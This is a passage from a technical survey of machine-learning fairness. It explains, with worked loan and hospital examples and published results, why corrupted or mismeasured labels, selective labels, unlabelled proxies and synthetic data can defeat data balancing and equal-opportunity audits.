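where P is the smaller group's share of positives in the whole population. (The bound can't exceed 1, and another limit applies when negatives are rare.) For a population with the loan example's cell sizes, P is 8%. Corrupting 1% of records can then add 6 points to the gap, and corrupting 5% can add 33 points.

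Neither more data nor balancing helps, because the theorem covers any procedure that starts from the corrupted file. The proof constructs two populations with different best classifiers and an adversary who makes their files look identical. Any algorithm given such a file will be wrong about one of the populations. Balancing can even make the problem worse. If the adversary turned ten of the lender's 1,000 records into false repayers in group 1, they would make up about a ninth of that cell, and full balancing would raise their weight along with the rest of the cell's.

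In a related theorem, the corrupted model is as accurate as any available model but has a larger gap than necessary. With 1% corruption and the loan example's cell sizes, the guaranteed excess is about 4.6 points. A lender that monitored only accuracy would not detect it.

These lower bounds describe worst cases, so they don't predict the effect of ordinary clerical errors. Konstantinov and Lampert also construct algorithms whose losses match the bounds up to constant factors when data is plentiful, so a low corruption rate limits the harm. The limit is weak when one group's positives are rare, and that rarity is often why the engineer wanted to balance the data.

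### When the label measures the wrong thing

An accurately recorded label can still be a poor measure of what matters. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. This care is for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm's label is the cost of a patient's care in the following year.

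The algorithm predicted costs well. It didn't use race, and black and white patients with the same score had roughly the same costs. But care for black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because poorer people face more obstacles to getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Replacing healthier white patients above that score with sicker black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill, would have raised the black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

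Balancing the training data can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. Suppose 100 people in each group need extra care. In group 0, 80 of them have high costs, but in group 1 only 50 do, because the other 50 see doctors less often. If the features predict cost perfectly, the most accurate model selects exactly the high-cost patients. It makes no mistakes in any cell, so reweighting the cells doesn't change which model is most accurate. Its equal-opportunity gap is zero when Y is high cost and 30 percentage points when Y is the need for extra care.

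This also explains why Blum and Stangl's repair wouldn't work here. Their relabelling affects sick patients at random, so a model can't learn which ones will be relabelled. The hospital algorithm's features, however, included the previous year's costs, which help to identify sick patients who receive little care. A perfect cost predictor would already satisfy an equal-opportunity constraint on the cost label, so the constraint wouldn't change it.

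Changing the label helped. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients and features but with different labels, then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
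| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels seem reasonable, and the models differ only modestly in the costs and illnesses they capture, but the share of black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a label combining health and cost, the excess of chronic conditions among black patients compared with white patients with the same scores fell by 84%. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

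### When only approved applicants have labels

Lenders never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that an equal-opportunity gap measured only on approved people is always zero. In the loan example, the lender sees 252 repayers in group 0 and 50 in group 1. It approved all of them, so both true positive rates appear to be 100%. The calculation leaves out the 48 people in group 0 and 30 in group 1 who would have repaid but were refused.

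The lender can use another model to predict the missing labels, but then the measured gap depends on that model's errors. For each group,

measured true positive rate = true rate × (1 − rejection rate × ε / φ),

where ε is how much the model overestimates the repayment rate of refused applicants, and φ is the group's base rate after filling in the predictions. If the model expects 10 repayers among the 336 people refused in group 1, instead of 30, the measured rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%. A gap of 21.5 points shrinks to less than one because of a prediction about 20 people who never received a loan.

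Valdrighi and colleagues propose approving some uncertain applicants to learn about them. Their algorithm gives more weight to approved people who resemble refused ones, and discourages lending policies that make the two groups too different. The algorithm assumes that anyone the lender might refuse has had some chance of approval under an earlier policy.

They tested the new algorithm in a simulation of repeated lending based on FICO scores. A profit-maximising algorithm had a true gap of 0.38. Three algorithms designed to limit the gap, but which measured it only on approved people, had gaps between 0.30 and 0.41, so their fairness constraints achieved little or nothing. The new algorithm's gap was 0.03, about the same as the 0.05 of an algorithm with access to everyone's true label. It also earned much less than the profit-maximiser, with lenders who started with 1,000 units of money averaging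 1,246 rather than 1,625. The simulation let the algorithm experiment freely, but a real lender would pay for those experiments in defaults.

### Audits that use biased labels

An unfair model can pass an audit that uses wrong labels, because the true positive rate includes only people whose recorded label is positive. If someone who repaid a loan is recorded as a defaulter, the rate leaves them out, and refusing them counts as a correct decision. The cost predictor in the hospital example would pass such an audit with a perfect score.

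Errors in the other direction can make a fair model look unfair. Suppose a model approves 84% of repayers and 16% of defaulters in both groups, but 20% of group 1's recorded repayers, chosen at random, really defaulted. The measured approval rate for group 1's repayers is then 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 16%, or about 70%, so an audit would show a false gap of about 14 points between the groups.

The same difficulty affects tools such as COMPAS, whose predictions researchers can usually check only against later arrests. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) examined how conclusions about such tools change under different assumptions about who offends without being arrested. On two criminal-justice datasets, even a small bias in the arrest label put those conclusions in doubt.

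Experiments on image segmentation, where a model outlines an object such as a tumour, allow a direct comparison between correct and biased labels. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 photographs of faces and shrank the outlines in some of the women's pictures. They measured how well the model's outlines overlapped with the reference outlines. Shrinking an outline marks pixels inside the face as background, which resembles relabelling positives as negatives, although overlap isn't a true positive rate.

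| Women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured on biased labels | Gap measured on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

As the labels got worse, the model appeared to become slightly fairer while the real gap tripled. Fairness penalties that relied on the biased labels didn't help. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, the real gap with these penalties was still 5.6 to 5.8 points.

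Balancing the groups in the training data doesn't protect against biased labels. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) reports that biased, partly automatic labels amplified the disparity between age groups in a model trained on age-balanced data.

Automatic labels can also mislead an audit if they are too similar to the model's own output. *False Confidence* (2026) evaluated the same predictions for 76 spine images against experts' labels and against automatic ones. The overlap score was about 0.89 with the experts' labels and 0.97 with the automatic labels, and scores varied much less with the automatic labels. Gaps between groups also shrank, but the lower variation made small differences between age groups statistically significant. The paper attributes these differences to anatomy and considers them too small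 to matter clinically, so an auditor using the automatic labels could have raised a false alarm.

Parikh and colleagues propose a way to look for biased labels without correct ones to compare against. They train models on part of the data, then count how often the models confidently disagree with the labels on the rest. As the share of women's pictures with shrunken outlines rose from zero to 25% and then 50%, the estimated label error rate for women rose from 3.1% to 9.3% and 15.0%, while the rate for men stayed at around 3%. When all of the women's outlines were shrunken, the signs of bias weakened because the models had learned to treat those outlines as correct.

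## Why a model trained on balanced data can still rely on group traits

A model trained on correct labels and equal cells can still violate equal opportunity, because its predictions also depend on the features. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correctly labeled loan records, with 250 people in each combination of group and outcome. The lender has one feature, a record of rent paid on time, and the credit bureau keeps such records only for group 0. All 250 repayers in that group have one, and nobody else does. Only 250 of the 750 people without a record repay, so the most accurate rule refuses all 750. It approves every repayer in group 0 and none in group 1.

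Group and label are independent in this file, yet the gap is 100 points. Balancing prevents the lender from predicting repayment from the group alone, but a feature can still predict repayment in one group and not in the other.

### Three kinds of feature

A causal graph shows variables as points and direct causes as arrows. If job losses make people default, an arrow runs from job losses to repayment. Two variables with no arrow between them can still be associated, for example because a third variable affects both. Schrouff and colleagues use these graphs to mark the associations that a model should ignore, then work out whether joint balancing removes them.

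Their running example is a classifier that identifies animals in photographs, with the habitat in the role of the group. They divide the features into three parts:

- Label-only features, such as the animal's shape, have a causal connection to the label but not to the group.
- Group-only features, such as snow or grass in the background, have a causal connection to the group but not to the label.
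- Entangled features have a causal connection to both. The colour of a bear's fur is one, if it depends on where the bear lives.

The rent record is entangled because it depends on both repayment and group. In Hardt and colleagues' Scenario I, the language spoken at home is group-only. A lender with a table of named columns might be able to sort the columns into these types. Nobody can sort the pixels of a photograph this way, so the model has to separate the parts itself during training.

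### When balancing is enough

Write L for the label-only features and R for all the rest. Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing works if the original data meet two conditions:

- Within each group, R is independent of both L and the label.
- Among people with the same label, L has the same distribution in every group.

On the balanced data, the chance that an applicant has label y is then proportional to

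P(R) · P(L | Y = y) · P(Y = y).

P(R) is the same for both labels, so it cancels, and the most accurate model ignores R. That model's average loss also doesn't depend on how strongly group and label are associated among the people it later assesses, as long as the overall base rate and the features within each cell stay the same.

An appendix to the paper proves that if L has the same distribution in every group among people with the same label, balancing doesn't change that. The weights cancel within each cell, as they do for a fixed model's true positive rates. A model that uses only L therefore satisfies equalized odds, which implies equal opportunity.

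Balancing removes the incentive to use group-only features, but this result also requires the label-only features to match across the groups already. The bell-curve version of the loan example meets both conditions, which is why balancing closed its gap. The appendix also assumes that somebody can isolate L, so its guarantee doesn't cover a model that has to find L in an image or a text.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and equal opportunity can hold where equalized odds fails. Schrouff and colleagues give an example in which the four combinations of group and label are equally common. The only feature is "yes" for everyone who has a positive label or belongs to group 1. Two thirds of the people with a "yes" have a positive label, so the most accurate rule approves everyone with a "yes". In lending terms, the rule approves every repayer in both groups, so the equal-opportunity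 gap is zero. But it also approves all of group 1's defaulters and none of group 0's, so the false positive rates differ by 100 points, which violates equalized odds. In the rent-record example, by contrast, all the errors fall on repayers.

Relying on a group trait can also narrow the gap. Suppose the score is an entangled feature that runs one unit too low for everyone in group 1. The best group-blind cut-off on the fully balanced file then leaves a gap of 24 points. If the lender also had browsing history that revealed each applicant's group, the most accurate model would use it to correct for the low scores with a lower cut-off for group 1, which would close the gap.

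### Balancing does not delete a causal link

Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing the data does not always remove the arrows connecting group and label while leaving the rest of the causal graph unchanged.

Suppose repayment depends on savings and local job losses, and job losses are more common where group 1 lives. Half of each group has large savings. The table shows 800 such applicants before and after joint balancing, which here gives every cell a weight of 200.

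| | Repay / default, original | Repay / default, balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, large savings | 180 / 20 | 129 / 33 |
| Group 0, small savings | 100 / 100 | 71 / 167 |
| Group 1, large savings | 100 / 100 | 167 / 71 |
| Group 1, small savings | 20 / 180 | 33 / 129 |

If job losses were no more common in group 1 than in group 0, half of each group would still have large savings. In the balanced data, however, about 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 have them. Balancing gives extra weight to people in group 1 who repay, and most of them have savings to fall back on. It therefore removes the association between group and repayment but creates one between group and savings.

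Balancing also leaves a gap in approval rates between repayers in the two groups. If savings are the only feature, the most accurate group-blind rule approves people with large savings, both before and after balancing. It approves 64% of repayers in group 0 and 83% in group 1. Savings are a label-only feature in the causal sense, but they fail the second condition because repayers in the two groups have different savings.

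The direction of causation therefore matters. With handwritten digits, the label causes the features, because the writer chooses a digit and then draws it. If nothing else connects the label with the group, a given digit will have the same range of shapes in both groups, and balancing should work. When the features cause the label, as savings do, the second condition usually fails.

### Digits, reviews and celebrity photographs

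Schrouff and colleagues tested this on data they had partly constructed, so they knew the graph. In the digit task, a model predicts whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. The group is represented by a strip of red or blue noise at the top of each image. In the original data, the strip is red for 95% of the digits below 5 and 10% of the rest. In the review task, the language model BERT predicts from the text of an Amazon review whether customers found it helpful. The group is represented by a meaningless suffix on common words, so "the" becomes "thexxxx" or "theyyyy".

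The score for violations of equalized odds is the average of two differences between groups, one among positives and one among negatives. If the model outputs yes-or-no decisions, the equal-opportunity gap can be up to twice this score. In the neutral test data in the table, group and label are not associated.

| Task and training data | Equalized-odds score | Accuracy on data like the training data | Accuracy on neutral data | Accuracy in the worst cell |
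|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, original | 0.539 | 93.7% | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Digits, jointly balanced | 0.018 | 87.1% | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Reviews, classes balanced | 0.542 | 65.8% | 55.8% | 9.2% |
| Reviews, jointly balanced | 0.060 | 57.4% | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| Digits with a second marker, jointly balanced | 0.094 | 76.9% | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Digits with an entangled colour, jointly balanced | 0.554 | 90.3% | 67.2% | 0.0% |

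(The paper's formula for the worst group uses the group alone, but a group with 0% accuracy would be impossible when accuracy is 67% over two equal groups. The last column must refer to cells.)

On the plain digits, balancing had the effect the theory predicts. A score of 0.018 limits the equal-opportunity gap to 3.6 points, and a simple classifier could no longer recover the strip's colour from the network's internal representation.

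For the reviews, the score also fell steeply, even though the text is a cause of the helpfulness rating and the sufficient conditions therefore don't hold. Accuracy on data like the training data fell from 65.8% to 57.4%, which Schrouff and colleagues treat as a large loss. But each model was tested on data like its own training set, and the model trained on unbalanced data could use the suffix as a shortcut. On the neutral reviews, where the suffix doesn't help, the balanced model was slightly more accurate. Both models predicted poorly, and a weak classifier has less room for a gap.

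The second marker is a green cross whose position depends on the digit's label and is also associated with the colour. Balancing label and colour weakened the association between cross and colour but did not remove it, and the model learned to rely on the cross. In loan data, any variable that nobody balanced could play the same role.

With the entangled colour, the strip is blue if the digit is large *or* the image belongs to group 1, so every training image with a red strip shows a small digit. In the neutral test images, the colour depends only on the group, so large digits in group 0 have red strips. A model that relies on the colour will misclassify all of these digits, which would explain the accuracy of zero in the worst cell. If so, the equal-opportunity gap is close to 100 points, near the top of the range consistent with a score of 0.554 (11 to 100 points).

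This failure depends both on entanglement and on how the test images differ from the training images. If the test strips had followed the training rule, every large digit would have been blue in both groups, and the colour would have misled the model only about small digits. The paper also reports no model trained on an unbalanced version of these images, so the 0.554 shows that the model was not fair after balancing, but not how much difference balancing made.

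The photographs come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task is to detect blond hair. According to the dataset's labels, half of the women are blond but only about 7% of the men. Training on a balanced sample of 4,096 pictures lowered the score from 0.243 to 0.125 and raised accuracy in the worst cell from 31% to 67%, but the new score still allows an equal-opportunity gap of up to 25 points. A simple classifier could still recover the perceived gender from the balanced model's representation 71% of the time, compared with 87% before. The larger models that Schrouff and colleagues trained, with up to 690 million parameters, didn't remove it either.

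### Adding a penalty during training

If balancing leaves a gap, an engineer might add a regulariser, a penalty that steers training away from unwanted solutions. Schrouff and colleagues used one that grows as the model's outputs for the two groups differ more among examples with the same label. Its effect on balanced data depended on the graph.

The penalty made almost no difference on the plain digits, because the model already ignored the colour. It helped with the entangled colour. At medium strength, accuracy on the neutral images came close to accuracy on the balanced ones, and accuracy in the worst cell improved markedly, which suggests that the model had gone back to using the digits. The penalty did harm with the green cross. Accuracy on the neutral images stayed low and accuracy in the worst cell fell to chance, probably because the penalty pushed the model to depend on the cross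 alone.

For the reviews, where the features cause the label, the recommended penalty instead pushes the model toward the same outputs in both groups, regardless of label. On the original data, this stopped the model's accuracy from depending on how strongly suffix and helpfulness were associated. On the balanced data, medium strengths of the same penalty increased that dependence.

In the savings example, the rule "approve large savings" approves half of each group among real applicants, so this penalty would not affect it. In the balanced file, the same rule approves about 40% of group 0 and 60% of group 1, so the penalty discourages the lender from using savings, its only useful feature. Each repair is defensible on its own, but balancing creates the difference in approval rates that the penalty then penalizes.

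On CelebA, a penalty without balancing lowered the equalized-odds score to 0.001, the best fairness result of any method in the comparison. Overall accuracy was 81%, but accuracy in the worst cell was only 15%. These figures are consistent with a model that labels nearly everybody "not blond", which is right most of the time but misses both blond men and blond women.

Schrouff and colleagues infer the likely cause from the pattern of failures. Pre-training the CelebA model on a large general image collection barely lowered its score, so a poor representation didn't seem to be the main problem. Under the penalty, the worst cell was weak, much as in the green-cross case, so they suspect that another variable is associated with both hair colour and gender. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is indirect. More generally, *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports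 that known remedies for such shortcuts, including penalties of this type, work only partially and that their effect varies a lot between datasets.

### An early warning from image recognition

Researchers had already suspected that unlabelled features prevent balancing from working. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied one network that labels objects in photographs from the COCO collection and another that labels activities in the imSitu collection. In imSitu, women appear cooking twice as often as men, and an earlier model had predicted cooking for women three times as often as for men.

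They measured bias by "leakage", how often a second network, the attacker, can correctly guess the gender of the person in a picture. Random guesses would be right half the time. Dataset leakage is the attacker's success rate when it sees only the true labels, such as "plate" or "cooking", and model leakage is its success rate when it sees only the first network's outputs.

For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues had to allow for the network's mistakes, so they randomly flipped true labels until these were as inaccurate as the network's predictions. They measured leakage from the noisy labels and defined bias amplification as model leakage minus this figure. They then discarded pictures until each label occurred about equally often with men and with women.

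| Dataset | Pictures of men / women | Leakage from true labels | Leakage from noisy labels | Leakage from the model | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, full | 16,225 / 6,601 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 3,078 / 3,078 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, full | 14,199 / 10,102 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 7,342 / 7,342 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 points |

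Balancing removed nearly all the leakage from the labels, but amplification was as large as before. They explain that an engineer can balance only what somebody has labelled. Suppose that men and women cook equally often in the balanced pictures, but children often appear in cooking scenes and nobody has labelled the children. The model can learn that children are a sign of cooking. Because children appear more often with women across the whole collection, they play the same part as the green cross, and the model will predict cooking too often for women.

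Leakage is only indirect evidence of unequal treatment. The attacker received the model's raw scores but only yes-or-no versions of the true labels, which contain less information. A model could leak gender through small differences in its scores that never change a decision. The table reports leakage rather than true positive rates, so it doesn't show how many cooking men the model missed. The balanced COCO model also had about a quarter as many training pictures, and its F1 score, an accuracy measure that combines precision and the true positive rate, fell from 54 to 43.

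The paper's remedy trains the network against an adversary that is trained to predict gender from the network's internal representation. On the full datasets, this cut amplification from 9.9 points to 4.6 on COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 on imSitu, while lowering the F1 score by only one or two points.

### Balancing a billion captioned images

Many newer image classifiers, such as CLIP, learn from pictures and their captions instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP scores how well any text fits any image. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class and picks the class whose caption scores highest.

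In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 such models, most of them on a billion image-caption pairs each, to test the effects of balancing the data. They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a general preference for one group, such as scoring "man" above "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of gender. Association bias is a tendency to connect an occupation more strongly with pictures of one gender.

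Balancing reduced both representation bias and association bias, but at different speeds. Representation bias depended mostly on the last data used in training, even when that data made up only 10% of the total. Someone who downloads a finished model could therefore correct this bias with brief further training, called fine-tuning, on balanced data. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent training on balanced data, whether that time came first or last. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore recommend balancing from the start.

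They also tried to balance proxies, which are other things in a picture that could connect an occupation with a gender. A model may link pilots with men even if the two are independent in the data, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere. They asked a language model for a list of proxies, which included "computer" and "briefcase", and made gender independent of these as well.

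Balancing the proxies as well lowered representation bias further, but association bias was worse than when the proxies were left out. This is probably because no set of weights could satisfy all the constraints at once, so the added constraints weakened the ones on occupations. A lender that tried to balance every column associated with group would face the same conflict between constraints.

Balancing with proxies still left large associations between gender and occupation, even with a newer architecture, better-filtered data and ten billion examples. The researchers showed the model one man and one woman and asked which of them had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced the difference between how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of photographs and from 28.4 to 20.5 on another. The model's general accuracy rose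 slightly.

These figures are closer to measures of demographic parity. They don't measure equal opportunity, because a portrait of a stranger has no correct occupation and so there is no true positive rate to calculate. For such pictures, any systematic preference is a fault.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, studied the same question by examining training data. LAION-400M is a public set of captioned web images used to train several CLIP models. The researchers used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender of about 200 million people in the images. For each of more than two thousand social categories, such as "sailor", they compared the share of women in the matching images with the trained model's gender bias. In a linear fit, the share of women accounts for 60–70% of the variation in bias across categories, both in CLIP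 and in the image generator Stable Diffusion.

The raw counts are a good predictor of which categories a model will skew. But Girrbach and colleagues observed existing models and didn't retrain any on altered data, so their study doesn't show that balancing the counts would remove 60–70% of the bias. They attribute the bias that the counts don't explain to indirect associations between words, non-linear effects or amplification during training.

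### Newer models used as classifiers

Better general-purpose models still have this problem, at least those that researchers have tested for it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) used vision-language models such as Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 to classify pictures without further training. The models did well on a fairly balanced set of faces. On CelebA and a harder set of everyday photographs, accuracy still differed between groups. Larger models were more accurate on average but sometimes had wider gaps, and switching to a different model helped more than enlarging the same one.

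Rebalancing has a similar limit in medical models that write reports on X-rays. In *FairLLaVA* (2026), reweighting and oversampling narrowed some gaps between groups, but they either left others large or noticeably lowered the quality of the reports. Several general models had small gaps only because they did poorly for everybody.

Language models can also classify rows of a table, such as the Adult census records, if someone writes each row out as text. Instead of training the model, an engineer can put a few labelled examples in the prompt. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that, without examples, small models predicted incomes no better than chance and had almost no racial gap. Adding examples made them more accurate and introduced racial bias with every selection method tested. The size of the bias depended more on how the researchers selected the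 examples than on the model.

Stronger models may not change this much. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared language-model methods for reducing bias with conventional methods trained on the full dataset. Its overall conclusion held on the Adult records when it tested GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash and two other large models, all since superseded.

Evidence about true positive rates is scarce. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested language models on tables combined with case notes. Most models had a lower true positive rate for women than for men, and the difference was especially large after fine-tuning on data in which men sometimes outnumbered women by more than four to one. The imbalance is a likely cause, according to the study, but confirming this would require fine-tuning a model on balanced records.

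Whether such a change would help may depend on how the model already represents the groups. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on eleven mixtures of two groups, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total number of records fixed. Adding more records from a group did not always improve accuracy on that group. A chest X-ray model was as accurate on old people when fine-tuned on none of their records as when fine-tuned only on theirs. By contrast, a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when that source was left out of fine-tuning.

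The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation, among examples with the same label, predicted the difference, while a group's initial scarcity and the model's initial accuracy on it didn't explain it. Alloula and colleagues prove that if this total variation distance is at most ε for each label, changing the groups' shares of the training data can alter a group's accuracy by no more than 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In two large radiology models, balancing by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised average accuracy within those groups by two or three points. These experiments changed only group shares, so they don't test joint balancing.

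Among repayers, the same distance limits the equal-opportunity gap of any rule that uses only the representation, just as it does for the features. But the distance is hard to measure. For a network that sorted digits into odd and even, the estimated distance between high and low digits was only 0.17, although the digits formed separate clusters. A small estimate therefore doesn't rule out a large gap, and a lender would still have to measure the true positive rates.

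## Whether fairness in training holds in use

A measured gap describes only the people in the sample. It can be close to zero in the training file but large among the next applicants because the training records were artificial, the applicants come from a different population, or the file held too few repayers to measure the gap.

### Synthetic records that only look fair

Synthetic data are records drawn from a model fitted to real records. A bank might publish them to protect its customers' privacy, and might also try to remove bias first. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) gives an example of how this can go wrong. The group influences one feature, and the label depends on that feature and on a second one unrelated to the group. The publisher copies the real data but fills in the group column at random.

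Suppose there are 800 loan applicants, half in each group. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only the first feature, home ownership. In group 0, 75% own a home, and in group 1, 25% do. In both groups, 80% of owners and 30% of non-owners repay, so the most accurate rule is to approve only the owners.

| | Real groups, 0 / 1 | Randomly assigned groups, 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Home owners | 75% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
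| Base rate | 67.5% / 42.5% | 55% / 55% |
| Repayers approved | 89% / 47% | 73% / 73% |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 42 points | 0 |

The published file has equal group sizes, equal base rates, and the same distribution of features among repayers in both recorded groups. The last of these comes closest to guaranteeing equal opportunity for a group-blind rule, but it applies only to the recorded groups, which are now assigned at random, and not to people's actual groups.

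A group-blind model trained on this file is the same model the lender would have learned from the real file, because the coin tosses changed neither the features nor the labels. The 42-point gap remains among real applicants, but the publisher has removed the information needed to detect it.

*FairGAN* (Xu and Zhang, 2018) tested this on the Adult census data, with sex as the group and high income as the positive label. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial records and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. FairGAN adds a second discriminator, which is trained to predict a record's group from its features and label, and trains the generator to produce records that both discriminators misclassify. One comparison method, a naive version, generates the features and labels normally and then assigns the group at random.

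The table shows the difference between the share of men and the share of women whom a linear classifier labels positive. The classifier does not use sex as an input.

| Training data | Gap on data of the same kind | Gap on real data | Accuracy on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.178 | 0.178 | 84.7% |
| Ordinary GAN | 0.134 | 0.171 | 83.6% |
| Randomly assigned groups | 0.002 | 0.158 | 83.4% |
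| FairGAN | 0.037 | 0.046 | 82.2% |

The naive version looks nearly perfect, and better than FairGAN, when tested on its own synthetic data, but it removes about a tenth of the gap when tested on data from real people. Two other types of classifier gave similar results.

FairGAN's own result is less certain than it appears in the table, because the 0.046 is an average over five generated datasets with a standard deviation of 0.042. A lender that generated only one dataset could do much better or much worse. Xu and Zhang attribute the improvement to the generated features being independent of the group, but that can't be the whole explanation, because randomly assigned groups are also independent of the features.

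FairGAN also changes the features and labels, and nothing guarantees that it changes them in the right way. In the paper's toy example, a single feature averages 1 in one real group and 3 in the other, and FairGAN generates values with similar averages for both. A lender that learned from such data to approve everyone above 2 would approve almost everyone in the second real group and almost no one in the first.

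These figures are for demographic parity. Xu and Zhang left equal opportunity to future work, so the experiment shows how misleading a test on synthetic data can be, but it doesn't show how large the error would be for true positive rates.

### Naively and truly fair data

Krchova, Platzer and Tiwald (2023), in *Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, call a dataset "naively fair" if it meets a fairness definition but models trained on it don't make fair predictions. Their example is resampling one group's favourable outcomes until the base rates match, which is close to what the lender's engineer has in mind. "Truly fair" data is built so that a model trained on it makes fair predictions about real, biased data.

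The method estimates each synthetic woman's chance of a positive label, adjusts these chances until their distribution matches the men's, and draws new labels from the adjusted chances. For one widely used type of model, it cut the average gap in selection rates on the Adult data from 0.198 to 0.013, measured on real records that neither the generator nor the classifier had used. Synthetic data without the adjustment left the gap at 0.198. The model's chance of ranking a random high earner above a random low earner fell from 93% to 89%. The researchers work for the company whose generator they used, but real, unused records are the right data for testing whether fairness holds in use.

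They chose demographic parity because it relates directly to the data, and a publisher can control it without knowing how well anyone's model will perform. Equal opportunity can't be controlled this way, and the earlier lottery example shows that equal selection rates don't ensure it.

### Fair for a named population

A definition that avoids naive fairness has to mention two populations. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) defines training data from a distribution P′ as fair with respect to a criterion and a target distribution P if the best predictor trained on P′ satisfies the criterion when evaluated on P.

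If P and P′ are the same, the definition is weak, because randomising the group column satisfies it. Sharma and colleagues' ideal distributions have this weakness, which is why one of them could have no gap itself and still leave a 15-point gap among real applicants.

To produce such data, DECAF starts from a causal graph and trains a separate generator for each variable, which produces that variable from its direct causes. When generating the new records, the publisher cuts chosen arrows in the graph by giving a generator a substitute value instead of the real cause. For demographic parity, the publisher cuts every link between the label and any feature associated with the group in the target population. The best model trained on the new records then doesn't need those features.

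On the Adult data, this reduced the gap in selection rates on real held-out records from 0.180 to 0.001. It also removed most of the information useful for prediction, and the chance of ranking a positive above a negative fell from 81% to 67%. With a milder version that let the model use occupation, hours, type of employer and education, the gap was 0.039 and the chance of a correct ranking was 77%. The guarantee assumes that the graph correctly shows which variables are independent, and that users have enough synthetic data and a flexible enough model to find the best predictor.

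Van Breugel and colleagues say that their method, DECAF, doesn't work for equal opportunity because that criterion depends on the final prediction. In the earlier example, savings were independent of the group, so DECAF's rule for demographic parity would leave them in, yet a model that used only savings had a 19-point equal-opportunity gap. This can happen because features that are unrelated to the group in the whole population can be related to it among repayers.

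A publisher can still check for equal opportunity by training a model on the synthetic file and measuring its true positive rates on real people from the target population. In *Synthetic Data*, a report for the Royal Society, Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) recommend that any tool built with synthetic data be evaluated on real data before it is deployed. This advice matters more because Ma and colleagues' theorem guarantees that adding generated records helps only when those records are close to perfect. But as van Breugel and van der Schaar point out, a publisher often doesn't know where people will use the models trained on its data.

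### When the applicants change

Real training data have the same problem if the lender opens a branch somewhere else. A group's true positive rate depends only on the model and on the features of the group's repayers, so a difference between the two places matters only if it affects those features. As with reweighting, changing the sizes of the four cells has no effect.

In the bell-curve version of the loan example, a single cut-off approves 84% of repayers in both groups. At a new branch, group 1's base rate is 60% instead of 20%, but its repayers' scores have the same distribution as in training, so the lender still approves 84% of them. At another branch, the base rate is unchanged, but the local credit bureau has thinner records on group 1, and its repayers score half a standard deviation lower. The lender approves only 69% of them, which creates a 15-point gap between the two groups'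 repayers that did not exist in training.

Changes in cell size are harmless only if the distribution of features within each cell stays the same, and often it doesn't. In the home-ownership example, suppose the lender trains and tests its model at a branch where half of each group own their homes. The model approves 73% of repayers in both groups. The lender then uses it at a branch where 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 are owners, and the gap between the groups' approval rates among repayers is 42 points. An owner's chance of repaying is the same at both branches, and so is a non-owner's. Each group's base rate differs between the branches because its share of owners does, so the share of owners among its repayers differs too.

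Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out which differences between groups leave their error rates equal. Among the simple cases they consider, this happens only when the model is group-blind and people with the same label have the same distribution of features in every group. If the groups differ in their features but people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, the best model generally has unequal error rates.

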